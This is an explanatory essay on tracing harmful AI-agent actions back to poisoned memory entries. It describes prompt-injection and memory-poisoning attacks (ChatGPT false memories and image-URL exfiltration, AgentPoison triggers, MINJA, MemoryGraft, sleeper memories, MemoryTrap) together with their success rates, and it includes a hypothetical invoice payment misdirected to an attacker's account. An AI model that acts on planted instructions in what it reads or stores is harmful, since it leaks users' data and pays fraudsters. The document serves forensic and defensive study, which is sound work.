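# Tracing an AI agent's harmful action back to a planted memory

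## How stored memory carries text from one session into a later action

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as answering mail, searching files or paying invoices. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker who gets a sentence into those notes can change what the agent does days or weeks later, in a session the attacker never touches. Security researchers call this memory injection or memory poisoning. Once somebody notices the damage, forensic attribution begins, and an investigator traces the harmful action to the stored text behind it, then to whoever supplied that text. How hard this is depends a great deal on how the agent's memory works.

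### Where an agent's memory sits

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) analyzes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and describes the loop that drives agents of this kind. Software gives the model some text. The model's reply may name a tool, meaning a function the software can run, such as "send this e-mail" or "open that file". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model only turns text into more text. Everything it reads before a given output is its context, and the software determines what that context contains.

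Between sessions the model keeps nothing. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a conversation leaves them unchanged. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells them to send the full conversation history with every request. So a chatbot that refers back to the start of a conversation can do so because the software sent the start again. (Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

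Anything that should outlast the session therefore has to be kept outside the model, in the memory store, which holds everything the agent saves and can read again later. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formally describes stored memory as affecting an agent's behaviour through retrieval, without changing the model's weights. This helps an investigator because a planted sentence sits in a file or a database row, where a person can read, copy and delete it, which nobody can do with a behaviour that training has spread across billions of weights.

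### The cycle of write, storage, retrieval and action

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, give a compact notation. The memory store is a set of entries, M = {m₁, m₂, …, mₙ}, each of them a piece of text. A user makes a request q. The software selects some entries for that request, R(q, M), which is a subset of M. The agent then produces an output

y = f(q, R(q, M)),

where f stands for the agent with its model, and y may be an answer or an action such as a payment. When something goes wrong, the investigator starts from a harmful event, (q\*, y\*, R\*): the request, the harmful output, and the entries retrieved for it.

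The formula leaves out two details that matter later. Whatever the agent reads during the session, such as a web page or an attached file, also enters the context, and M changes over time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, accounts for the second by indexing M by session. Before session t, the software retrieves from Mₜ₋₁, the store as the previous session left it. After the session, it computes Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session (the request, the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the final reply) and U is whatever the memory software does with that record. Each session starts with a fresh context, so in this set-up the planted text itself can get from one session to the next only through the memory system.

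A write, the event that creates or changes an entry, can start in several ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, count four:

- Some text tells the agent outright to remember something, and the agent saves what it was told.
- The operator's standing instructions ask the model to save whatever seems useful, and the model judges that something qualifies.
- The software condenses the conversation, because the context is full or the session is ending.
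- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a procedure for next time.

The incoming text determines the entry only in the first case. In the others, the model selects what to keep and how to word it, so an attacker's sentence may look quite different once stored. Yang and colleagues classify what they find in a memory store after an attack as exact copies, rewrites that preserve the meaning, or fragments.

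An entry also may not stay as the agent first wrote it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that a well-designed memory system does more than append entries. It also summarises them, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. The agent's actions determine what gets stored, and the stored entries influence its later actions, so one bad write can contaminate many later steps.

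Agents retrieve stored memory in two main ways. Some search for entries related to the current request. The software converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and it returns the entries closest to the request. Other agents load a fixed body of memory into every session, whatever the request. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, loads a snapshot of its memory when a session starts, whereas OpenClaw, according to Dash and colleagues, retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The researchers planted instructions in the memory of both agents, running the same model, and then made a related request in a new session. When the instruction had been saved, it showed in the agent's behaviour 64.7% of the time on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. They attribute the high HERMES figure to automatic loading, which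 is plausible, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

Gruber and Hilgert describe OpenClaw somewhat differently. In the version they examined, the platform also inserts a curated file, MEMORY.md, into the instructions the model reads, and tells the agent to read the two latest daily notes at the start of a session. An investigator would have to establish which description applies to the installation in question, because that determines what belongs in R\*. An entry that never reached the context cannot have shaped the output directly, however malicious it looks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) also distinguishes the whole repository from the part the agent retrieves at a given moment.

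In the last step, the software places the retrieved entries next to the request, and the model reads it all as one continuous text. Nothing in that arrangement reliably separates instructions from data, or the user's words from a stranger's. According to Dash and colleagues, the agent treats a retrieved entry as trusted knowledge, without any check on its origin.

### What the store contains

Four kinds of material turn up in memory stores, and they give an investigator different things to work with.

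Saved user facts are the most familiar kind of stored memory, such as a time zone, a preferred airline, or a rule about who approves what. OpenClaw keeps them in plain text files. USER.md holds details about the user, and the agent adds to a dated daily log when the user says something like "remember this". The entries are short and readable, but they may not show whether the user stated a fact or the agent picked it up from a web page.

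An agent may store records of what it did in past tasks and how they turned out, so that it can repeat what worked. Dash and colleagues call this experience memory. They distinguish it from procedural memory, which contains step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They consider procedures the more dangerous target because a planted step directly controls what the agent does, while a planted fact only informs the model's reasoning.

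A model's context has a limited size, so when a long conversation approaches the limit, the software asks the model to summarize it, a process called compaction. The model picks out what seems important from everything in the context, including web pages and tool results. Dash and colleagues note that the prompts for this step typically do not ask the model to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. A single sentence in a summary may therefore draw on both the user's words and an outsider's.

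The fourth kind of store is an indexed document collection, in which the software has split manuals, contracts or correspondence into searchable passages. A passage usually keeps the wording of the document's author, which makes it easier to match to its file. Anyone with permission to add a file can put text into the store, and the agent may never have written any of it.

### Prompt injection, and what persistence adds

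Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in the text a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, what its user wants. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record agents' behaviour, describes the indirect form, in which the instructions sit in a web page, document, e-mail or tool result that the agent fetches. The attacker then needs no access to the agent, because the agent only has to read that content.

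An injection of this sort ends with the context that contains it, unless the agent saves it to memory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an e-mail containing an instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address, falsely presented as the user's own preference. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the preference once and apply it to every invoice from then on, long after the e-mail has left its context.

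*MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, calls such attacks "temporally decoupled" because the text enters in one turn and the harm occurs in a later one. The text can arrive through user input, a tool's output or a message from another agent. In the experiment in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a malicious instruction enters memory in session 1, two harmless sessions follow, and the agent has a chance to act on the instruction in session 4. The software wipes the conversation history between sessions. Otherwise, the agent could reread the instruction in the old conversation, and the experiment would measure ordinary prompt injection over a long context. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted content can induce false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models.

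The two sessions may be about unrelated work as well as far apart in time. One set of tests in *MemoryDojo* mixes office tasks, travel, banking and chat messages, all sharing a single memory. If several users share a store, the agent can also save a planted entry in one user's session and retrieve it in another's. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), describes a false fact resurfacing weeks later "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

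### A changed bank account

Suppose a small company uses an office assistant of this kind, with one memory store shared by the whole accounts team. In session 1, a clerk asks it to summarise a document from a supplier. The document has a one-line notice near the end that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. The assistant writes the summary and also saves a note that payments to this supplier should go to the new account, since an office assistant should remember a change of bank. The clerk never sees the note. Sessions 2 to 8 deal with travel bookings, a contract and the office calendar.

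In session 9, three weeks later, a different employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The invoice has an amount and a reference number but no bank details. A search of the store, now M₈, returns three entries: the note about the new account, a record of the previous payment to the old account, and a saved preference that invoices under €5,000 need no second approval. The assistant pays €4,200 to the new account. A month later, the supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid.

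In the notation, q\* is the request to pay, y\* is the transfer, and R\* is the set of three entries. Investigators have to answer three separate questions.

A list of what the agent retrieved does not show how much each entry contributed to the action. The note is the most likely cause of the transfer, because the account number appears there and nowhere else in R\*. But the approval preference also played a part, since without it a person might have checked the transfer before it went out. The record of the previous payment listed the old account, so the assistant had conflicting information and followed the note.

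**Which write created that entry?** If the note is unchanged since the assistant first saved it, the write in session 1 created it. But if the memory software had merged everything about this supplier into one overview in session 5, the entry in R\* would carry the date of that session, when the assistant was working on a contract and no supplier document was open. Yang and colleagues track the two cases separately, as persistence when the agent retrieves an entry from the original poisoned write, and as propagation when later sessions have written the planted content into new entries or into old, harmless ones. The payment can also spread the content. After session 9, the assistant may well save a record of a successful transfer to the new account, and next month's search would then find two entries supporting the use of that account.

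**Where did the stored text come from, and who was behind it?** A log of the write, if one exists, might name the assistant as its author and the clerk as the user, but the account number came from the document. That document could be a forgery, a genuine document altered by someone with access to the supplier's mailbox, or the work of a dishonest employee at either company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of agent incidents should contain, makes the general point that an incident may be caused by the person who started the process, its input data, a malicious tool or another agent to which the work was delegated. At best, the investigator can use the memory store to trace the number back to the document. Going further requires mail headers, file histories and probably a phone call to the supplier.

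Answering one question does not answer the others. The company could delete the note and stop further losses without learning where the note came from. It could also find the forged document and still have no proof that the document's text led to the payment through the note.

### Why an ordinary timeline falls short

An incident timeline lists events in order, and the investigator looks for something unusual shortly before the damage. This works well for an attack where someone opens a malicious attachment at 10:02 and an unknown program starts at 10:03. It also works reasonably well inside a single agent session. Gruber and Hilgert found that an investigator can often use OpenClaw's session transcripts to trace the chain from the user's request, through the model's recorded reasoning, to the tool call.

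For session 9, that chain consists of a request, a memory search and a payment. The employee and the assistant both acted within their authority, and nothing in the chain looks like an attack. An investigator who examines only these steps will probably blame the employee's carelessness or an error by the model.

Extending the timeline back to session 1 brings in the right event along with hundreds of irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues do not treat order in time as a relation between events, because one step can follow another without depending on it. In their example, a flat log (a plain list of events) shows that an agent retrieved a web page and later called an e-mail tool, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. In the supplier case, the log would list the document, the contract and the travel bookings before the payment, without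 showing which of them the payment depended on.

R\*, the record that would connect the two sessions, may be missing. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store the full context it assembles for the model. Tan and colleagues sensibly suggest rerunning the same retrieval to reconstruct R\*, but this requires the store as it stood before session 9, and by the time the supplier complains, the assistant has been writing to it for another month. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns of the reverse problem with document stores, where a forensic copy captures one moment and may lose value as the live store changes.

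The operator may also have deleted older logs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's minimum retention period of six months can end before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. They consider it an open question how much of the activity before an incident an operator needs to log. Six months of logs would cover the three weeks between the note and the payment here, but could miss the note if the supplier sent only one invoice a year.

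## What planted-memory attacks write, and the traces they leave

Researchers have been planting memories in working assistants since at least 2024, and their attacks leave quite different traces. Some put the attacker's sentences into the memory store. In others, the agent writes the entry itself, and the attacker's text exists only in a document that somebody may since have deleted.

### False memories in ChatGPT

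In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a stranger could write to ChatGPT's memory, a feature OpenAI had recently introduced. He put instructions into a Google document and then referred to the document in a chat. ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. His post about these tests on the blog Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, also describes success with an uploaded image. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT read his page without calling its memory tool. He got around this only some of the time, for instance with a page that requested a picture as well as a memory.

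When ChatGPT wrote to memory, it displayed the notice "Memory updated" in that conversation, and the user could click on it to inspect the change. The user could also open a list of all saved memories and delete any of them. The notice is more useful than the list for tracing an entry, because it links the entry to one conversation and so to any document the user had brought into it.

When ChatGPT loaded memories into a new chat, each had a date next to it that could mislead an investigator. Rehberger found that it was not the date the memory was written, and he could not work out what it was. He also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes called its tools at random, so an odd entry does not prove that anyone planted it. A simple injection could also delete all of a user's memories, which would presumably remove the evidence of earlier writes.

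OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed because the flaw let outsiders alter a user's stored profile and every later conversation that relied on it.

In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more damaging version, which Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* made public that September. It worked against the ChatGPT app for macOS. When a user opened an untrusted page or document, ChatGPT saved an instruction to include an image, which could be invisible, in its replies, with the user's words in the image's web address. Each time the app loaded the image, it sent those words to his server. ChatGPT adds saved memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, as Tenable's *HackedGPT* also describes. The leak therefore continued in new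 chats unrelated to the original page or document.

Rehberger first reported this kind of leak in April 2023, and OpenAI added a check against it to the web version of ChatGPT that December. But each app had to run the check itself, and the macOS and Android apps were released without it. Version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app fixed the leak in September 2024, but a web page or document could still write memories.

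An investigator would have more evidence here than with a plain false memory. The saved instruction had to direct the images to a server, so the entry probably contained the server's address. If the user's organisation kept network logs, they would contain a request to that server for each leaking reply, along with the leaked words. Rehberger adds that an attacker could use the same channel to send ChatGPT new instructions. In that case the entry might contain little more than an instruction to contact the server, and the instructions that caused a particular harmful action might never have been in the memory store.

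### Entries in the attacker's own words

An entry is easiest to match to its source when the attacker wrote all of it. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can add a few records directly to an agent's memory or document collection, for example because an outside company hosts it or because it takes in Wikipedia pages that anyone can edit. Each planted record pairs an ordinary request, with a short trigger phrase inserted, with an example of the harmful action. When a later request contains the same trigger, the software retrieves the planted records and the model imitates the action. Without the trigger, the agent behaves normally.

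The attacker chooses the trigger by calculation. The search looks for a phrase x that minimises

L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x).

The first term falls as the embeddings of requests containing the phrase move away from the centres of the ordinary requests. The second falls as those embeddings move closer together, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search also requires the phrase to read naturally in a sentence and the model to produce the intended action. The planted records therefore end up in a tight group far from everything else in the store, which makes retrieval reliable. This grouping should also help an investigator who has a copy of the store and can compute the same distances, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

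AgentPoison tested attacks on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, but the agents retrieved one in 82% of triggered cases, and the attack succeeded end to end in 63%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success above 80%, which probably measures a different stage from the 63% figure.

AgentPoison also requires someone to put the trigger into the later request, unlike the invoice example, in which the attacker had no part in the final session. If the operator keeps the requests, an investigator can look for an unusual phrase that appears in both the harmful request and a retrieved entry, then try to find out who supplied it.

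Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, doubted that such triggers would work on a memory that keeps changing. They point out that AgentPoison assumes a fixed collection, whereas an agent's memory grows with every conversation and mixes each retrieved record with different neighbours. Their own attack sends the agent one message that combines words typical of a topic, so that the software will retrieve it for that topic, with a short command optimised to work at many positions in a long prompt. On MemoryOS, a research memory system, they report retrieval rates of up to 35.4% and attack success of up to 76.6%. The success rate must exclude cases where the software failed to retrieve the entry, since otherwise it could not exceed the retrieval rate. MemoryOS stores each message together with the agent's reply, so an investigator should still be able to read the attacker's complete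 text.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither a trigger nor direct access to the memory store. The attack starts with a README, the introductory file in most software projects, that contains runnable code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a new memory store from ordinary and forged records and saves it in a folder that later sessions share. Each forged record describes a task the agent supposedly completed, includes an unsafe step such as skipping the tests or uploading files to an outside server, and carries a label such as "validated". Whenever a user requests something similar, the software retrieves the record by matching both words and embeddings, and the agent copies the steps that appear to have worked.

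They tested this on MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent, running GPT-4o. A few forged records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved on ordinary tasks. The attack depends on the agent running code it finds in documentation. Dash and colleagues later tried forged precedents that contained no code, only text that the agent had to decide to save. OpenClaw saved them in 31.67% of cases and HERMES in 73.33%. Once saved, they influenced a later session 11.72% of the time on OpenClaw and 35.45% on HERMES.

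MemoryGraft leaves several traces: the README, the code inside it, any log of the agent running that code, and new store files with creation times. Because the code gives the same result every time, an investigator could rerun it on an isolated machine and compare the records it produces with those in the store. However, Srivastava and He note that a document could instead direct the agent to fetch the records from elsewhere, so the README would not contain them. The agent also saves each task it considers successful, so the unsafe step may spread into records of real work it did for users who had nothing to do with the attack.

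### Entries the agent wrote itself

An ordinary user with no special access can get an agent to write the false memory itself. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, MINJA, which requires only that all users share one memory store. Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's records whenever anyone asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now under B's number. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question and reasoning as an example for later use. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the explanation a little each time. The agent retrieves its earlier examples and keeps reasoning the same way, until a plain question about A makes it look up B.

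A later user is most likely to retrieve the record from that last round, which contains the least evidence. Its question is harmless, and the agent wrote the false statement in the answer. The useful evidence is in the neighbouring records. Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 questions for each target and shortened the explanation in four or five steps, so the store should contain runs of nearly identical questions with progressively shorter explanations. If the records include user names, an investigator can trace those runs to an account. Memory software that merges near-duplicates could destroy the pattern.

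The experiments covered a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old models. On average, 98.2% of the malicious questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target got the attacker's result. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

Searching an agent's memory for suspicious entries does not work well against the MINJA attack. Dong and colleagues found that the embeddings of malicious records were mixed in with those of harmless ones. They also had GPT-4o screen incoming questions. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it flagged 123 of 135 malicious questions on one medical database, but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. On a shopping agent, it flagged only 53 of 135 malicious questions.

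Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that MINJA's success depended on idealised conditions. They attacked a health-record agent twice, once with an empty memory and once with six legitimate records already in it, two of them about the targeted patient. With the legitimate records present, attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, success recovered to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama-3.1-8B.

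The objection has some merit, but the study by Sunil and colleagues is narrow. It used a single pair of patients and selected records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This method favours records that mention only the patient in the question, whereas Dong and colleagues mostly used embeddings. Dong and colleagues also did not always test on an empty store. Their health-record agent started with four legitimate records and received 50 harmless questions during the attack, though none about the target. So correct records about the same patient probably account for much of the drop that Sunil and colleagues saw. More records of any kind may also make the attack less successful. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the MIMIC-III medical database, but it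 stayed above 80% on another medical database and on the shopping agent.

With Llama, Sunil and colleagues recorded successful injection in 99.95% of the attempts that then never affected an answer. A poisoned entry can evidently remain in a memory store without affecting answers, so an investigator who finds one has not yet shown that it caused the harm.

They also built a filter that gives each candidate entry a trust score and logs the question, the score and the reasons for the decision. Running on GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including the benign ones. Running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were malicious. Such a log would be good evidence of what the agent saved, but its scores could mislead anyone who used them to rule entries out.

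#### Sleeper memories

In the attack described in *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker does not talk to the agent and only prepares a document, web page or code repository that a user will bring into a chat. This material contains reusable instructions that get the assistant to save a false claim about the user, such as a preference for one brand. The attacker may also word the claim to resemble later requests, so that those requests retrieve it. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because it may do no harm until a relevant request arrives. It also cites a Microsoft report on recommendations planted in assistants' memories.

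The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. One group of these memories concerned preferences, beliefs and conversation, and another concerned what the agent does with its tools.

| Stage | Memories about conversation | Memories about actions |
|---|---|---|
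| Written, when the assistant controls its own memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Written, when a separate program manages memory | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Acted on once retrieved, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Acted on once retrieved, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |

Each range runs from the lowest of the six models to the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in all four write ranges, but it still acted on 60% of the action memories that reached it with a related request. When all stages were combined and a separate program managed retrieval, the attack succeeded on related requests in 41.0 to 73.9% of conversation cases and 3.0 to 66.0% of action cases. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

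The retrieval figures come from a set-up in which a second model selects the relevant memories. An assistant that loads every memory into every chat always loads the planted one. If the software selects memories, an investigator should start with entries on the same subject as the harmful request. Checking only those entries would miss some cases, because the tested software retrieved action memories for up to 18% of unrelated requests.

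The entry's wording is less helpful. The instructions that caused the write stay in the document, and the researchers counted a write as successful if the saved memory had the right meaning, whatever its exact words, so searching old documents for the stored sentence could find nothing. The traces also depend on which program wrote the entry. If the assistant has its own memory tool, the transcript should contain the call that saved the entry. With a separate memory manager such as Mem0, another process reads the conversation and saves what it selects, possibly some time later, so the assistant's transcript would contain no sign of a write.

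Failed attempts can leave evidence too. When an attack failed, Claude more often refused openly to save the planted claim, while the other models mostly ignored it without comment. A refusal in an old transcript could point to a hostile document that succeeded elsewhere. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks in the public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. These results confirm that the attacks carry over to real products, but they aren't a general success rate because every attack tested had already worked.

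### What each kind of write leaves in a log

Dash and colleagues distinguish their four kinds of write by what triggers the write and what determines the stored text. They did not study logs, but these two properties indicate fairly well what an investigator might find.

The comparison of HERMES and OpenClaw above comes from Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench. It has 3,240 test cases in seven areas such as e-mail, calendars and web browsing, each with a hostile instruction in material that the agent handles during a task. All the tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw saved the hostile instruction to memory in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. Dash and colleagues call these rates "attack success", but they measure only whether the agent saved the instruction, so they aren't directly comparable with the MINJA figures.

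When the text openly commands the agent to remember something, the log should contain that text and, soon afterwards, a memory call in much the same words. This is the easiest case to trace, but in one variant the text asks the agent to save something the next time the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion. The write then comes straight after the user's own message, so an investigator could easily conclude that the user approved it. OpenClaw saved these delayed commands in 67.89% of cases, compared with 18.25% for immediate ones. Rehberger used a similar delay against ChatGPT in 2024, with less reliable results.

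When an agent saves a memory under the operator's standing policy, the planted text contains no command to save it. The log would contain an ordinary-looking document followed by a memory call in the agent's words. The instruction that led to the call is in the system prompt, so an investigator would need the version in force on the day of the write. Attackers exploit this route with text that reads like a company rule or a routine fact, which can lead investigators to blame the model. OpenClaw saved such facts in only 8.33% of cases and HERMES in 64.50%.

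Scanning old inputs for attacks would also miss many of them. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best, used as supplied, caught 84.44% of the attacks with recognisable signals such as commands or repetition, but only 42.50% of those without.

When compaction writes the planted memory, there may be no single message that explains it. The log might contain only a compaction event and the resulting summary, which may be the first place the harmful wording appears. To make a claim seem important, the attacker repeats it in the input, word for word or in paraphrase, and may make the text long enough to force a compaction. The attack worked in 45.10% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.17% on HERMES, which compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. An investigator can look for one claim recurring across several sources shortly before the compaction.

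The last kind of write turns a finished task into a procedure. Only HERMES supports it, and there the attack succeeded in 58.33% of cases. The trace is a new or altered procedure file after a task that seemed to go well. HERMES keeps revising its procedures as it uses them and treats each run without an error as confirmation, so the current file may date from long after the attack and be worded differently from the original. To find when the bad step was added, the operator would need to have kept older versions of the file.

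In all of these cases the hostile text may be a tiny part of the record. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the attacker does not alter the user's requests, the system prompt or any later tool results, so the harmful session looks as ordinary as the one in the invoice example. Other attacks leave obvious traces. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack through tool inputs because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times. Simply removing duplicates would have defeated the attack, and without that step the repeated entries would be hard to overlook.

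### Memory files overwritten by a script

An attacker can also change the memory store without going through the model. Researchers at Cisco did this to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which keeps its memory in files on the user's computer. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by one of the researchers, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

The user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One package contains a script that runs during installation with the user's permissions. The script overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer. It also changes a global settings file so that a command runs before each prompt and adds its output to the context. Finally, it edits the user's shell configuration to turn memory back on if the user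 had switched it off.

In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into its system prompt. After the attack, it advised a user to store a secret key in a source file and commit it to the project, and gave no security warning.

The change persisted across projects, sessions and restarts. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned memory can also reach other users and subagents, the helpers to which a main agent passes work. That is plausible where they share memory, but Cisco has published a demonstration only on a single user's machine and mentions spread to teammates only as a risk.

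Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it considers a computer's user and any script running as that user to be trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

MemoryTrap suits conventional disk forensics better than the other attacks do. The package, the installation command and the changed files may all still be there, and the memory files of unrelated projects would have nearly the same modification time. The agent's transcript would contain no memory call, because the model saved nothing. The script also replaced the files' previous contents, so an investigator would need a backup to see what was lost. Deleting the false memories would leave the altered settings in place, and the command in them would keep feeding text to the model.

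The table lists the evidence that could survive each attack. None of these researchers measured how often that evidence survives, so the last two columns are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Attack | What the memory store contains | Evidence elsewhere | What can break the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories in ChatGPT | Short statements taken from a document or image | The "Memory updated" notice, the conversation, the document | Misleading dates; deletion of all memories |
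| ChatGPT exploit on macOS | An instruction to load images from an outside server | Requests to that server; the original page | No network logs; new instructions sent from the server |
| AgentPoison | The attacker's complete record, with the trigger | The trigger in the harmful request; the edit history of the document collection | The operator keeps no requests |
| MINJA | A harmless question with false reasoning by the agent | Earlier questions with longer explanations; the attacker's account | Merging of similar records; records without user names |
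| MemoryGraft | Forged records of past successes | The README, its code, the log of the agent running it, new store files | Records fetched from elsewhere; genuine later records that repeat the unsafe step |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | A false claim about the user, possibly reworded | The document; a memory call or the memory manager's log | A deleted document; a delayed write by a separate program |
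| MemoryTrap | Memory files with new contents | The package and its script, altered settings, file modification times | No backup of the earlier files; later edits that change the file times |

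## What it means for a memory write to have caused an action

A poisoned entry can sit in a memory store without affecting any answer, so an investigator needs a definition of "caused" before blaming such an entry for a payment. The definition has to work in a store full of duplicates, fragments and legitimate entries. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on such definitions for decades, and their standard examples, such as two arsonists in one forest, apply quite well to memory stores.

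### Stored, retrieved, used and needed

Four statements about an entry m are easy to confuse:

- m was in the memory store when the harmful request arrived.
- The software retrieved m, so m was one of the entries R\* in the model's context.
- The model used m, in the sense that the text of m influenced the output.
- Without m, the harm would not have happened.

Good records can show whether the memory store contained an entry and whether the software retrieved it. It is harder to establish whether the model used the entry, because that depends on what happened inside the model, and whether the agent would have taken the same action without it, because that session never took place.

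A logged call to the memory tool does not show what the agent saved. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* tested 29 hosted versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with a forged compliance memo containing an instruction to forward outgoing mail to an outside address. GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash called the tool without storing the attacker's address. On one hosting service, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored a security alert instead of the forwarding instruction.

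An agent can also store an instruction and act on it only when it gets a certain kind of request. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent mail to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no mail of any kind. When the user asked them to send the mail in a small follow-up test, they sent it to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. An entry's effect therefore depends on the request, so a test of the entry has to use the request from the harmful event.

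A 2026 Stanford course project found a much wider gap between retrieval and use. The students trained a small model to write false memories for a finance assistant, such as a wrong rent figure, and then asked the assistant about the same fact. The software retrieved the false memory in 96.5% of 600 test episodes, but the assistant gave the false answer in only 8.83% (53 episodes). It did so more often when it had no transaction data (10.7%) than when it could see part of a ledger (6.8%). The project covered only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and six facts. The success rate ranged from 24% for the size of a paycheck to zero for two other facts, so the average is weak evidence about other assistants.

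*MemPoison* makes this distinction in its scoring by recording whether a filter blocked the write of each planted entry, the software failed to retrieve the entry, the agent retrieved it without effect, or it caused the bad answer. To tell the last two apart, the researchers remove the entry from the retrieved set and run the request again. One group of attacks spreads the harmful content over several entries. When the software retrieved all of them, they caused the bad answer in 83.6% of cases. In the remaining cases, the whole attack was in the context but made no difference.

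An entry can be necessary for an action even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the software retrieves only three entries, and a routine entry about the supplier takes the third place instead of a warning to confirm bank changes by phone. If an investigator deletes the routine entry from the store and repeats the search, the warning comes back and the payment may stop. Deleting the entry only from the context would change nothing, because the warning would still be missing. "Without m" can therefore mean that m is removed from the store or only from the context, and investigators should specify which one they tested.

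### The but-for test and where it fails

The simplest definition is the but-for test: an entry caused the harm if, but for that entry, the harm would not have happened. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume. Let h(S) be 1 if the agent does the harmful thing when S is the set of entries in its context, and 0 if it does not. The score of an entry m is then

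h(R\*) − h(R\* without m).

Investigators can estimate this by removing the entry and replaying the task.

In the invoice example, the assistant would presumably have paid the old account without the note about the new one, so the note scores 1. The harm needs to be described narrowly here. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest where heavy rain in April prevents a fire in May, and lightning then burns the trees in June. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it didn't cause there to be a fire. Similarly, the note caused the money to go to the wrong account, but the company would have spent €4,200 on that invoice anyway.

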